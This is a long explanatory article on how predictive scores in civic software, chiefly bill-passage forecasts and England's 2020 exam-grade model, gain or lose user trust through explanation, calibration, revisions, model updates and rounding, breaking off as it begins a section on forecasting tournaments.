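# Transparency of Predictive Scores in Civic Software: Why Unexplained Scores Lose Trust and What Explanation Can Restore

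## Predictive scores in civic software and what makes them black boxes

Civic software is software that public bodies use to make decisions about people, or that people use to follow, predict or deal with government. Much of it displays scores, which are numbers or categories that a predictive model assigns to individual cases, such as a 12% chance that a bill becomes law or a "high" risk that a benefit claim is fraudulent. The model is often a black box, meaning that users cannot see, or cannot follow, how it produces a score from its inputs.

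Some scores forecast what government will do. A lobbyist, company lawyer or curious citizen can look up a bill's odds of passing and is free to ignore them. Someone misled by the odds may waste a trip to the capital or miss the chance to object. Public bodies also score people. A welfare office may rank claims by risk of fraud and investigate those at the top, and a child-welfare agency may score a hotline call to help decide whether a caseworker visits the family. A mistake in these cases can deprive a household of its income, put innocent parents under investigation or leave a child in danger. The people affected never asked for a score and may not know that one exists.

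Mistakes in scores about people are also harder to find than mistakes in bill forecasts. The public record shows whether each bill was enacted by the end of its session, so anyone who saved the forecasts can check them against the results. An agency that uses fraud scores to choose which claimants to investigate seldom learns whether the others committed fraud. Bill forecasts therefore make it easier to see how a score is produced and how to check it.

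### From past bills to a probability

Developers build a predictive model from past cases with known outcomes. To predict whether a bill will become law, for example, they record features of past bills, such as the sponsor's party and the number of cosponsors, and whether each bill became law. A training procedure then searches for the rule that best predicts those outcomes. One common rule, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Another, the decision tree, sorts bills into groups by a series of questions, such as whether the sponsor is in the majority party or whether there are more than ten cosponsors. A bill's score is the share of past bills in its group that became law. The software scores a new bill by applying the same rule to its features. Neither rule requires a theory of why bills pass, and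 the scores are accurate only to the extent that new bills follow the same patterns as past ones.

Nay (2017), in *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model*, documented such a model for the US Congress in detail. John Nay, then a doctoral student at Vanderbilt University, had first posted the work in 2016. Part of the model works on the text of bills. It uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a neural network learns by predicting each word from its neighbours, so that words with similar uses end up with similar numbers. Nay trained one language model of this type on bills that became law and another on bills that failed, and scored every sentence of a new bill with both. Bayes' rule then combines the two scores with the share of earlier bills from the same chamber that became law:

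P(enacted | sentence) = L₁p / (L₁p + L₀(1 − p))

Here p is that earlier share, and L₁ and L₀ are the likelihoods of the sentence under the "enacted" and "failed" language models. If p is 4% and the sentence is three times as likely under the "enacted" model, the result is 0.12 / 1.08, or about 11%. Even fairly strong evidence leaves the probability low because so few bills pass. The bill's text score is the average over its sentences.

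The other inputs describe context, including the sponsor's home region, years in Congress and committee posts, the size of the sponsor's party in the chamber, the number of cosponsors, the month of introduction, and the subject and length of the text. Nay fed these inputs and the text scores to three models: a logistic regression, a random forest (many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data) and a gradient boosted machine (trees added one after another, each correcting the errors so far). Another logistic regression learned how much weight to give each of the three.

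Nay tested the model only on bills whose outcomes were not in its training data. He trained it on Congresses that had already ended, predicted the outcome of every bill in the next two-year Congress, then moved forward one Congress and repeated the process. He did this for seven Congresses, from the 107th (2001–2003) to the 113th (2013–2015). The test covered 68,863 bills, of which Congress enacted 2,513, or about 3.6%. That percentage is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in the whole class of cases.

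With a base rate this low, counting right and wrong predictions is nearly useless. Nay points out that a model which predicts "never" for every bill is right 96% of the time and misses every law. He used measures that take the probabilities into account. The Brier score is the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 for enacted, 0 for not), averaged over all bills; lower is better. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen enacted bill above a randomly chosen failed one; 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

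| Forecast | AUC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the chamber only | 0.58 | 0.035 |
| Text only, as introduced | 0.76 | 0.035 |
| Context only, as introduced | 0.83 | 0.031 |
| Text and context, as introduced | 0.85 | 0.029 |
| Text only, newest version | 0.93 | 0.027 |
| Context only, newest version | 0.87 | 0.028 |
| Text and context, newest version | 0.96 | 0.021 |

On the day a bill is introduced, the full model ranks bills well but improves on the base rate only moderately by the Brier score. Its results look much better with the newest data, partly because a bill with a second version has usually advanced already. For 87% of the test bills, the newest text was still the original because those bills did not advance.

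Base rates also depend on which bills are counted. The Erdős Institute's *118th Congress Project* (2024), a small modelling exercise, counted 15,366 bills introduced by June 1, 2024, with about seven months of that Congress left. Of these, 64 had become law, which is 0.4% of all bills introduced but 79% of the 81 that had passed both chambers. A sensible forecast has to jump as a bill clears each stage, so a change in the score is not in itself a fault.

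Anyone can now ask a general-purpose language model for a prediction instead of building a model. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using such models in econometrics, contains prompts that supply a bill's summary and request a 1 or a 0 for each chamber. One version adds an instruction to use nothing from after the bill's introduction date. However, a model trained on later text may already have learned the outcome. Nay's procedure prevents this by its order of training and testing, but an instruction in a prompt can't guarantee it.

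### How the forecasts reached the public

GovTrack, a free website for following federal legislation, was showing a probability of passage on its bill pages by April 2012, as Durusau noted in *GovTrack Adds Probabilities to Bill Prognosis* (2012). In 2017 the site's "prognosis" line began to show scores from PredictGov, a service from Skopos Labs. Nay had founded the company with the law professors J.B. Ruhl and Oliver Goodenough. GovTrack had about 10 million unique visitors in 2016, so these forecasts had a general audience.

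Their best-known early case was the American Health Care Act, the Republican bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act. PredictGov gave it a 15% chance of enactment after its introduction on March 20, 2017. The service recalculated its scores every 24 hours, but this one did not change in the days before House leaders cancelled the vote on March 24. Vanderbilt University's *Curious what Congress will do?* presented the outcome as a success for the forecast, which had "foreseen" that the bill would be shelved. This was premature, because the House passed the same bill on May 4 by 217 votes to 213, as Voteview's *Key Vote 115th Congress > House > Vote 255* records. The bill then failed in the Senate and never became law, which was the outcome the forecast had favored. But a single bill can neither confirm nor refute a 15% forecast, since about one in seven such bills should pass. The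 number is also easy to misread, because 15% sounds low but is about four times the base rate in Nay's data.

PredictGov partly explained its scores. According to Vanderbilt University's *Recent Ph.D.’s AI platform weighed 100s of variables*, users could see how similar measures had fared and which main factors contributed to the current score, and subscribers got finer analysis. Nay told the Centre for Public Impact's *Inside the legislation lab* (2017) that a 20% forecast should come with the factors that raise or lower it. He also conceded that people working inside the legislative process doubted the system's predictive power. The product also used economic trends, which Nay does not list among the inputs in the paper, so someone who read the paper to understand a score on GovTrack would have been reading about a similar but different model.

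The forecasts moved into a professional product in February 2020, when the legal research service Westlaw Edge launched Legislative Insights, a feature supplied by Skopos Labs (Above the Law, *Westlaw Uses AI To Prove Legislatures Are Entirely Predictable*, 2020). The ABA Journal's *New feature in Westlaw Edge predicts legislative outcomes* describes the feature's "Probability of Enactment" score as based on more than 250 factors, including gross domestic product. The count suggests effort, but a lawyer can't use it to learn which factors affected the score of a client's bill.

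### What current products disclose

Most public information about today's tools comes from the companies that sell them, so it shows what they choose to disclose, not how well the tools work. FiscalNote, which sells legislative tracking to government-affairs staff, has disclosed a good deal, though not in one place. In *How Predictable is Your State?*, three of its researchers, Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), used about a million state bills to predict which would reach a vote or debate of the full chamber. They built separate models for each chamber, 400 in all. Using information available when a bill was introduced, the models were right 86% of the time on average, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome in that state. Adding later events, such as amendments and committee votes, raised the figure to 94%. The paper also plots predicted probabilities against actual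 frequencies, and Eidelman and colleagues report a close match.

The product itself comes with less explanation. Stowe (2025), in *Bill Forecasts in PolicyNote*, a post on FiscalNote's blog, explains that each bill gets two scores per chamber, one for reaching the floor and one for passing once there. Stowe names the strongest influences (party in power, geography, timing and cosponsorship), notes that users can view earlier scores, and warns that "the passage of time alone" can change a forecast. The post gives no weights or accuracy figures. The scores also draw on issue sentiment and outside groups' policy ratings, which the 2018 models did not use, so customers have to extrapolate the current scores' accuracy from a paper about an earlier system.

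LexisNexis' *Legislative Outlook Forecast* describes a tool that reports forecasts only as Low (under 40%), Medium (40–60%) or High (over 60%), and these broad categories themselves affect credibility. The tool also shows the past passage rate for bills at the same stage, a helpful base rate that most sites leave out. LexisNexis lists what the forecast ignores: the bill's text, votes, the sponsor's intentions and competing business in the chamber. Its claim that the 2018 forecasts were right more than 80% of the time is weaker, because it does not explain how a Medium forecast can be right or wrong, or how often simply following the past rates would have given the right answer.

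OBrien (2024), writing for the rival tracking service BillTrack50, mocks forecasts from a "complicated proprietary algorithm" and predicts instead that any given bill will probably fail, because 85% of state bills do. OBrien also has a product to sell, and the 85% excludes resolutions, which pass more easily. Eidelman and colleagues put enactment at over 30% of state legislation. Even with that lower failure rate, any service's accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always predicting failure.

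Smith Moses' small tool for forecasting bills in the New York legislature may be the most open one currently available. Its *Methodology* sets out the entire formula. Nine factors add or subtract points, and the total, kept between 0 and 100, becomes the percentage. A companion bill in the other chamber adds at least 12 points. Timing adds 13 points in January, 10 in April and 7 in May. The bill's status then limits the percentage, so an ordinary bill in committee cannot exceed 35%.

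Five of the nine factors, including the governor's likely support and the risk of organised opposition, are judgements by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 models. Based on the published ranges, these five account for 80 of the 151 points by which the factors can vary, but the formula does not explain why GPT-6.1 rated the governor's support at 4 and not 11. Smith Moses also publishes no track record. A total of 30 points means a 30% chance only if about 30% of bills with that total pass, and the formula alone cannot show whether they do.

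### A bill that falls from 12% to 6%

A hypothetical Library Broadband Bill would pay for internet connections in rural libraries. On Monday, a bill-tracking site gives it a 12% chance of becoming law. On Thursday, the site lowers that to 6% without explaining why. A librarian who has followed the bill for months, and was thinking of travelling to Washington to speak for it, now has to work out what the drop means.

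The fall could have many causes. A cosponsor may have withdrawn. The month may have changed from April to May, which under Smith Moses' timing points would alone take three points off a bill, half of the fall in this case. The vendor may have corrected an error in its data or released a model update, which can alter a score even when the facts of the case have not changed. The librarian cannot tell which of these happened, and she cannot know from the page that 6% is still better than the average bill's odds.

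The article *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning, any of which could apply here. One is deliberate secrecy. The vendor may know that losing the cosponsor lowered the bill's score by five points, but keep the weights secret because competitors would copy them. A public agency that scores claims for fraud has another motive, because a claimant who knew the rule could learn to evade it. Disclosure, even if only to an auditor, removes this source of opacity.

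Disclosure does much less to address complexity, which comes from how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates. Nay's model combines three others, two of them made of many decision trees, and the effect of one more cosponsor can depend on the committee, the month and the bill's wording. Nay did estimate the direction and size of each variable's effect across all bills. Those estimates describe the model's general tendencies, but explaining why one bill's score fell on a particular day requires methods designed for single scores.

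The remaining source of opacity is the reader's lack of technical training. The librarian could find nearly everything in Nay's paper and still give up at "regularized logistic regression". She could follow Smith Moses' points table far more easily, because it requires only addition. A single product can also have more than one source of opacity. Smith Moses' formula is not secret, but the GPT-6.1 judgements it uses are among the hardest things in the field to follow.

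### Accuracy, calibration and trust

A score's transparency does not determine its quality, so judging quality requires a separate set of terms.

Accuracy is how well a model's predictions match what happens. If the tracking site labels 100 bills "will pass" or "will fail" and 90 turn out as labelled, its accuracy on those bills is 90%.

Scores are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so if the site gives 200 bills a 12% chance, about 24 should become law. A site that gave every bill in Congress a 3.6% chance would be well calibrated over the long run but useless, because it would not distinguish a bill renaming a post office from a tax reform. Calibration can't be judged from a single outcome. If the Library Broadband Bill dies in committee, the librarian will not learn whether Monday's or Thursday's score was better, because failure was by far the more likely result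 under both.

Trust here means being willing to rely on a system despite having something to lose if it is wrong. If the librarian cancels her trip because of the 6%, she is trusting the site, and if the site is wrong, she has given up a chance to help the bill. Researchers measure trust by what people say or by what they do, and the two can differ. For example, she might say in a survey that she doesn't trust such numbers but still cancel her trip because of one.

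Credibility is how expert and reliable the source of a prediction appears to its audience. A lawyer may well take a score of 6% more seriously under the Westlaw name than on a free website, even if Skopos Labs' model produced both.

Warranted trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is. A good test case in Nay's paper is H.R. 3590, which began as a short bill on housing taxes for members of the armed forces and, shortly before its enactment, was the 906-page Affordable Care Act. A forecast based on the text as introduced would have been about a different law. A user whose trust is warranted relies on the score for a routine bill and discounts it heavily for one whose text congressional leaders might replace. To do the same, the librarian would need to know which kinds of bills the site has scored wrongly before, but she has only the two scores, 12 and 6.

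## How people react when a prediction changes unexpectedly

Four different events can make a score surprising, and on a bill-tracking page they may look identical.

The simplest is an expectation violation, a result that differs from what the person had reason to expect. It can happen even when the score hasn't changed. If the librarian had first looked up the Library Broadband Bill on Thursday, after a hopeful talk with one of its sponsors, she might have expected 30%. A score of 6% would have disappointed her even though she had never seen another score for the bill.

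But she had seen 12% on Monday. If a cosponsor withdrew on Tuesday, the site revised its forecast because of new facts, and both scores may have been sound when she read them. If nothing happened to the bill and the vendor switched to a new model on Wednesday, the scores are conflicting estimates of its chances, and the newer one is not necessarily better.

If a bill passes, a site that labeled it "will fail" was wrong, but a site that gave it a 6% chance of passing may not have been, because one outcome can't refute a probability.

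A reader who can't tell these events apart may mistake a revision for an admission of error, or blame the model when the score fell because the bill lost a cosponsor. Coarse rounding can also confuse readers by making the displayed score jump when the model's number has barely changed.

### Why a sound forecast has to move

Even a good forecaster's prediction has to change if it starts between 0 and 100%, because it must reach 0 or 100% once the outcome is known. Some algebra gives the average size of the change.

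When the Congress ends, a bill's score becomes 1 if it has passed and 0 if it has failed. If the forecast is calibrated at every stage, then among bills with the same score history, the share that eventually pass equals the latest score. The next revision must therefore average zero across those bills. If bills at 12% fell to an average of 10% a week later, only about 10% of them would pass, and the 12% would have been too high.

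Now call the revisions d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ. Together they cover the whole distance from p to the outcome. Squaring that distance gives the sum of the squared revisions, plus twice the product of every pair of revisions. The products average zero, because the later revision in each pair averages zero whatever the earlier one was. This leaves:

average of (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) = average of (outcome − p)²

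The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the right-hand side is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For a bill at 12%, this comes to 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The fall to 6% contributes 0.06², or 0.0036, which is about 3% of the total. By this measure the revision is small, although it halved the bill's predicted chances.

Some scores change far more than others. A drop from 12% to 0 is a squared change of 0.0144, while a jump from 12% to 100% is one of 0.7744. Most people who follow a bill at 12% will see its score fall, and a few will see it jump.

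Outsiders can also use the formula to check a site's scores without knowing how its model works. Anyone who has saved the scores of several thousand finished bills can add up the squared revisions for each bill, then compare the average total with the average of p(1 − p). Too much movement suggests that the scores change too much in response to news or jitter for no reason, as they might after careless model updates. Too little movement suggests that the scores are slow to reflect news. The check requires many bills, so the librarian can't use it to judge whether this particular fall was justified.

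### Grades lower than learners expected

The best-known experiment on unexpected scores, reported in Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), was based on a dispute over homework grades in a large university class. Some teaching assistants had graded more harshly than others. The instructor calmed the students by promising a statistical adjustment to make the grades fair, but upset them again by announcing the original and adjusted grades. Kizilcec recreated these stages in an online course whose learners graded one another's essays.

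Each learner also graded their own essay, and Kizilcec treated this grade as what the learner expected. A final grade more than two points lower counted as a violation of that expectation. An algorithm that corrected for harsh, lenient and careless graders produced every final grade. Kizilcec randomly assigned the learners to three groups. One group of 39 saw only the final grade, described as the grade they had received from their peers. A second group of 34 read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for their peers' bias and accuracy. This was a process explanation, a general account of how a system works. The third group of 30 read the same explanation and also saw the raw peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

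All 103 learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and process explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
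| Grade, process explanation and raw peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Without an explanation, learners with a disappointing grade trusted the system more than a point less than the others did. This gap closed when learners were given an explanation of the process, but it reopened when they also saw the raw grades. Kizilcec offers two possible reasons for the reversal, which the experiment can't separate. The extra numbers may have confused people, who reported understanding the system less well than those given the process explanation alone. Or the numbers may have drawn attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to the disappointing result.

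In the table, trust among disappointed learners was 0.70 points higher with the process explanation than without it, but among satisfied learners it was 0.48 points lower. Lower trust among satisfied learners therefore accounts for about two fifths of the closing of the gap between the two groups. Kizilcec reports no effect of transparency on satisfied learners, and the difference may be due to chance. With six groups averaging 17 people each, an experiment can easily miss a real difference of that size or produce a false one.

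Kizilcec names the small sample and the reliance on questionnaires as limitations and calls for replication in other settings. The content of the explanation also limits the result. People with low grades read that the system had corrected for harsh graders, which is reassuring, and Kizilcec suspects that this emphasis on fairness may have been necessary. A paragraph about logistic regression would not reassure the librarian in the same way. The explanation also did not help learners check their grades, since few of them can have understood its reference to "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades".

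These learners saw a single grade, lower than they had hoped. None of them saw their grade change, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how people react when a score falls between Monday and Thursday.

### Revised forecasts and wrong forecasts

Weather forecasters have long worried about how the public reacts to revised forecasts. In October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned on a Wednesday of destructive winds on Saturday. By late Friday the danger had clearly lessened, but they delayed toning down the public forecast because they wanted to protect trust by staying consistent. The extreme winds never arrived, and critics around the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

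*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) reports three experiments testing whether revising a forecast reduces trust more than getting it wrong. Burgeno's doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (2022), describes those experiments in full and adds a fourth. University students played an adviser who decides whether schools should close for snow. They saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday, and were to recommend closing if they expected six inches or more. They lost two points for closing and six for staying open in heavy snow, and earned cash for the points they had left at the end. After each decision, they learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecasts.

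Half of the forecasts changed between Monday and Tuesday, and half of the Tuesday forecasts were wrong. The next table shows how much trust people lost after a changed forecast and after a wrong one, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Experiment | People analysed | Loss from a revision, before the outcome | Loss from a revision, after the outcome | Loss from an error |
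|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Errors reduced trust more than revisions did every time, but the first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. All of its errors crossed the six-inch line that decided whether schools should close, but only half of its revisions did. In the third experiment, every revision and error was two inches and crossed the line, and the loss of trust from revisions rose to 0.61. If the fall to 6% makes the librarian cancel her trip, her case is closer to the third experiment than to the first.

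Forecasters often have to choose between updating a forecast and leaving it alone at the risk of being wrong. In the first experiment, the average trust rating on a six-point scale was 3.25 for revised forecasts that proved right and 2.96 for unrevised forecasts that proved wrong. Participants also trusted the revised forecasts more in the second experiment. In the third, the ratings were 3.21 and 3.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore give forecasters no reason to withhold an update, but issuing one may earn them only slightly more trust.

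Participants also used the revisions sensibly. When they estimated the snowfall, they gave Tuesday's forecast at least seven times the weight of Monday's. A change between the two forecasts also made them more cautious. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed schools 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% if it had been the same.

The fourth experiment tested whether stating the uncertainty reduces the loss of trust. Burgeno took the forecasts from a real storm in February 2017, so revisions and errors varied in size much as they do in practice. The analysis covered 398 students, each of whom judged 130 pairs of forecasts. Half saw only the predicted inches of snow, and half also saw the probability of six inches or more.

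This time, revisions slightly raised trust. Each additional inch between Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 8%, while each inch of error increased them by about 15%. Revisions therefore caused no loss of trust that the probabilities could reduce. The probabilities did raise trust overall, and they slightly reduced the effect of errors. An inch of error increased the odds of a lower rating by 14% with the probabilities and by 17% without them. Participants who saw probabilities also made better decisions about closing.

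Burgeno suggests that revisions raised trust because they alerted people to uncertainty. But large revisions tended to come with high chances of heavy snow, so people may have been responding to the kind of storm rather than to the change in the forecast. In the three earlier experiments, which controlled the amounts of snow more tightly, revisions lowered trust.

Stated probabilities may help only if they are calibrated. Half of the participants in the first experiment also saw probabilities, ranging from 30% to 60%, but heavy snow followed half the time regardless of the probability stated. The probabilities had no detectable effect on trust, and Burgeno thinks this may be because they were unreliable.

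These results are hard to apply to bills for two reasons. First, participants learned the outcome within minutes, whereas the librarian may wait months to learn what became of the bill. Ratings made before the snow fell are closer to her situation, and they show the smallest losses. Second, weather forecasts change from day to day because the weather data change, and participants had no reason to suspect another cause, but on a bill-tracking site the vendor may have caused the change.

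### When the model changes and the facts do not

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, studied what happens when a model update changes the explanations people see. Online workers judged 15 cases with a model's help, learned that an updated version was replacing it, and judged 15 more. For each case, they saw a recommendation and the two features that had contributed most to it. All the updated models made the same recommendations, but their explanations differed. Depending on the group, the features shown were the same as those the old model would have shown, about half the same, or almost entirely different.

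In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most knew little about. In two others, with 394 and 412 people, participants judged whether borrowers would default on loans. In one of the loan experiments, the first model gave reasons that most people consider irrelevant, such as living in California and having opened a first credit account in August. For the groups whose reasons changed, the updated model gave more sensible ones, such as income and credit score. In the other loan experiment, the reasons changed from sensible to odd.

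None of this reliably changed how often people followed the model. In the mushroom task, it did not change their stated trust either. In the loan tasks, an almost complete change of reasons raised stated trust by about 0.27 standard deviations when the new reasons were sensible and lowered it by about 0.20 when they were odd, but both estimates are consistent with no effect. Among participants who had shown they understood the first model, the increase and the decrease were each about 0.52 standard deviations and clearly different from zero.

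People judged the updated model partly by whether its reasons matched what they already believed. That is an unreliable basis for trust, because a model can predict well from features that seem odd and poorly from features that seem sensible. In all three experiments, people who understood the first model and noticed a larger change tended to think the new model was more accurate, though nobody had told them how accurate either model was. Wang and Yin suspect that people assume new versions are better, as they do with other products.

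Because the recommendations stayed the same, these experiments do not show how people react when an update halves a score. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) is a philosophical paper about such changes. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" to mean that even experts who inspect a model cannot say why its current version gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input.

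The usual explanation, a list of the factors behind Thursday's 6%, can be entirely correct about the new model and still leave out why the old one gave 12%. After an update, what users have learned about a system may also no longer apply. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which updates disrupted people's sense of when to rely on a model. People and model together performed sharply worse, and recovered only as users adjusted.

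One objection is that this holds software to a double standard, since doctors change their minds and medical guidelines change every few years, often without patients or even other doctors knowing why. Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur, and gives the example of hospital staff who lost trust when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the coronavirus pandemic. But a human expert can answer questions about a change of mind, while a small update to a model can alter its outputs dramatically, and one model may affect millions of decisions. The point about answering questions is weaker in civic settings than in hospitals, because a claimant may never get to question the official behind a decision, but the point about scale applies equally to both.

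Hatherley considers several remedies. Developers could compare the two versions directly to explain why this bill got 12% then and 6% now. Researchers have developed few methods for this, and the results would probably be approximations that could falsely reassure people. Developers could also publish an "update card" with each version, listing changes in its performance, training data and known weaknesses. The card would describe the model in general but wouldn't explain why one bill's score fell, and a vendor that updates every other day would struggle to write one for each version.

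Another remedy is to choose updates that preserve what the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct recommendations that the new model also gets right. The score works for recommendations about whether to treat, but it does not transfer directly to probabilities such as 12%.

A simpler option for a bill-tracking site is to keep the old model and run it on the new facts. Suppose the old model would have given the Library Broadband Bill 9% on Thursday, when the new model gave 6%. New facts then account for three points of the fall and the update for the other three. The split depends on which change is counted first. If the new model would have given 8% on Monday's facts, the update accounts for four points and the new facts for two. The site could publish either split as long as it stated which one it used. The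 librarian would still not know why the new model rates the bill lower, but she would know how much of the fall came from new facts about the bill.

Notices about every update would soon overwhelm users, so Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, ask which changes a provider should disclose, when and to whom. They note that users may be unable to use information about an update because nobody recorded it, because it is in technical documents they can't reach in time, or because it is too detailed or too abstract.

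The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or alters its purpose. Many routine retrainings don't meet that definition but can still change how users should read the outputs. For these, Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for telling users about a change once it is large enough to affect how much they should rely on the system. They illustrate the proposal with a medical example but do not test it on users. The right threshold would depend on the stakes. A three-point shift might need no notice on a bill page but a prominent one where an agency uses the score to cut someone's benefits.

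### England's exam grades in 2020

In summer 2020, a statistical model determined the grades of a whole year group in England, and many grades were lower than teachers had proposed. The government had cancelled exams in March because of the coronavirus. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of their students in each subject.

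Ofqual did not want to award the teachers' unadjusted grades for A-levels, the school-leaving exams that decide many university places. Those grades would have raised the share at B or above from 51.1% in 2019 to 65%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools had also graded more generously, which would have been unfair to students at stricter ones.

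The model instead predicted how many of each grade a school should receive in each subject. It started from the school's past results and adjusted for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. The teachers' rankings then determined whose grades moved up or down. For example, if a college's record pointed to four A grades among its 40 chemistry students and the teachers proposed ten, the students ranked fifth to tenth would probably drop to a B, however good their own work was. Where a subject had fewer than 15 students, counting past years, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical method could predict grades reliably for such small groups.

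Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that the model lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades teachers proposed, raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. About 184,000 of the 274,566 students, or 67%, had at least one grade lowered.

Ofqual considered ease of explanation when choosing its model, and it made parts of the method public before the results. Three weeks beforehand, its *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) explained that adjustments would depend on each school's past results and its students' earlier attainment, and that most reductions would be by one grade. Schools Week's *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year* (2020) reported the warning that a "substantial number" of students would have a grade adjusted. The full 319-page account came out on August 13, the same day as the A-level results, as listed in FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels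 in summer 2020* (2020).

Four days later, students were told they would receive the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. For 97.8% of A-level entries, that was the teacher's grade.

Late publication can explain only part of this failure. A student who had read all 319 pages a month earlier would have learned that their grade depended partly on how earlier students at their school had done. The explanation included no reason based on the student's own work, because the model did not use it. Students who also knew what grades their teachers had given them were in much the same position as Kizilcec's third group, since they had both an account of the procedure and the unadjusted grade. But they had far more to lose than a learner with one disappointing essay grade, and many could see that the adjustment had lowered their grade.

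The method also treated schools unevenly. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose from 2019 by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges, which are state-funded and usually large. Ofqual attributes such differences mainly to small classes, whose students kept their teachers' generous grades. It found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) adds that adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups overall, but larger for better-off students at the top grades and for poorer students at lower grades. Even so, a reader who understood the rule about small classes had a specific reason to think it unfair. Explaining a method can lower trust by revealing a real weakness, and that loss of trust is warranted.

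The published accuracy figures did little to reassure individual students. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, it placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. By that standard, a B for someone who would have earned an A counts as accurate, although that student could lose a university place as a result. Nobody could check the 2020 grades against exam results, because the exams never took place. Ofqual wrote of students who believed they would have done better, "We will never know." It offered them an autumn exam that could raise their grade, but the result could not show what they would have scored in the summer.

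## Percentages, rounding and credibility

An exam grade is a coarse output, meaning that people see fewer distinct values than the model produces. At the hypothetical college with four A grades for 40 chemistry students, the students ranked fourth and fifth might have been almost equal, but one would have received an A and the other a B. The students ranked fifth and tenth might have been far apart and still both received a B. Bill-tracking sites create the same two distortions when they round a probability or replace it with a word.

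How many steps a site should show depends partly on precision, or how finely a number is stated. Software can print 12.3718% as easily as 12%, so extra digits don't show that a prediction is good. If a site gave every bill in Congress a 12.3718% chance of passing, its predictions would be very precise but badly calibrated, because only about 4% of bills pass.

Intelligence analysts use "confidence" to mean how sound a basis the forecaster has for the number. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a fair coin. Most people would put the chance of heads at only 50%, but with high confidence. A 6% score based on thousands of similar bills likewise deserves more confidence than a 6% score for a kind of bill Congress has rarely considered, but the librarian cannot tell from the number which one she is looking at.

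### Rounding the Library Broadband Bill

Suppose the tracking site rounds to the nearest ten. Monday's 12% appears as 10%, and so does Thursday's 6%. The bill's chances have halved, but the librarian sees no change. Now suppose another bill moves from 14.9% to 15.1%, perhaps only because the vendor retrained the model. The display jumps from 10% to 20%, and anyone following that bill will think its chances have doubled.

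Broad categories hide even more. LexisNexis labels any score below 40% Low, so the Library Broadband Bill's score could rise from 12% to 39% and the label would still be Low.

The Brier score gives the cost of rounding. Suppose a model's calibrated score is p but the site displays q. The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected squared error of the display is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

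The first term on the right is the error that remains even with the exact score, because nobody knows how the bill will turn out. The second is the error that rounding adds. Showing 6% as 10% adds 0.0016 to an unavoidable 0.0564, an increase of 2.8%. Showing 54% as 50% adds the same 0.0016 to 0.2484, an increase of only 0.6%.

Coarse steps therefore do the most harm when the base rate is low. With a base rate of 3.6%, rounding to the nearest ten shows a bill with average odds as 0%. A bill at 0.4% and one at 4.9% also appear as 0%, though the second is twelve times as likely to pass. This rounding can add up to 0.0025 to a bill's expected Brier score. On the day of introduction, Nay's full model beat the base rate by an average of only 0.006, so the increase for one bill can equal about two fifths of the model's average gain. Rounding to whole percentages adds at most 0.000025.

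The Brier score also understates the problem with a displayed 0%. Taken literally, 0% means that the bill can't pass, and a reader who believes that has no reason to keep following it. The logarithmic score, another common measure, gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the bill passes.

### What rounding costs human forecasters

The best evidence on the value of precision in political forecasting comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave percentage forecasts on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

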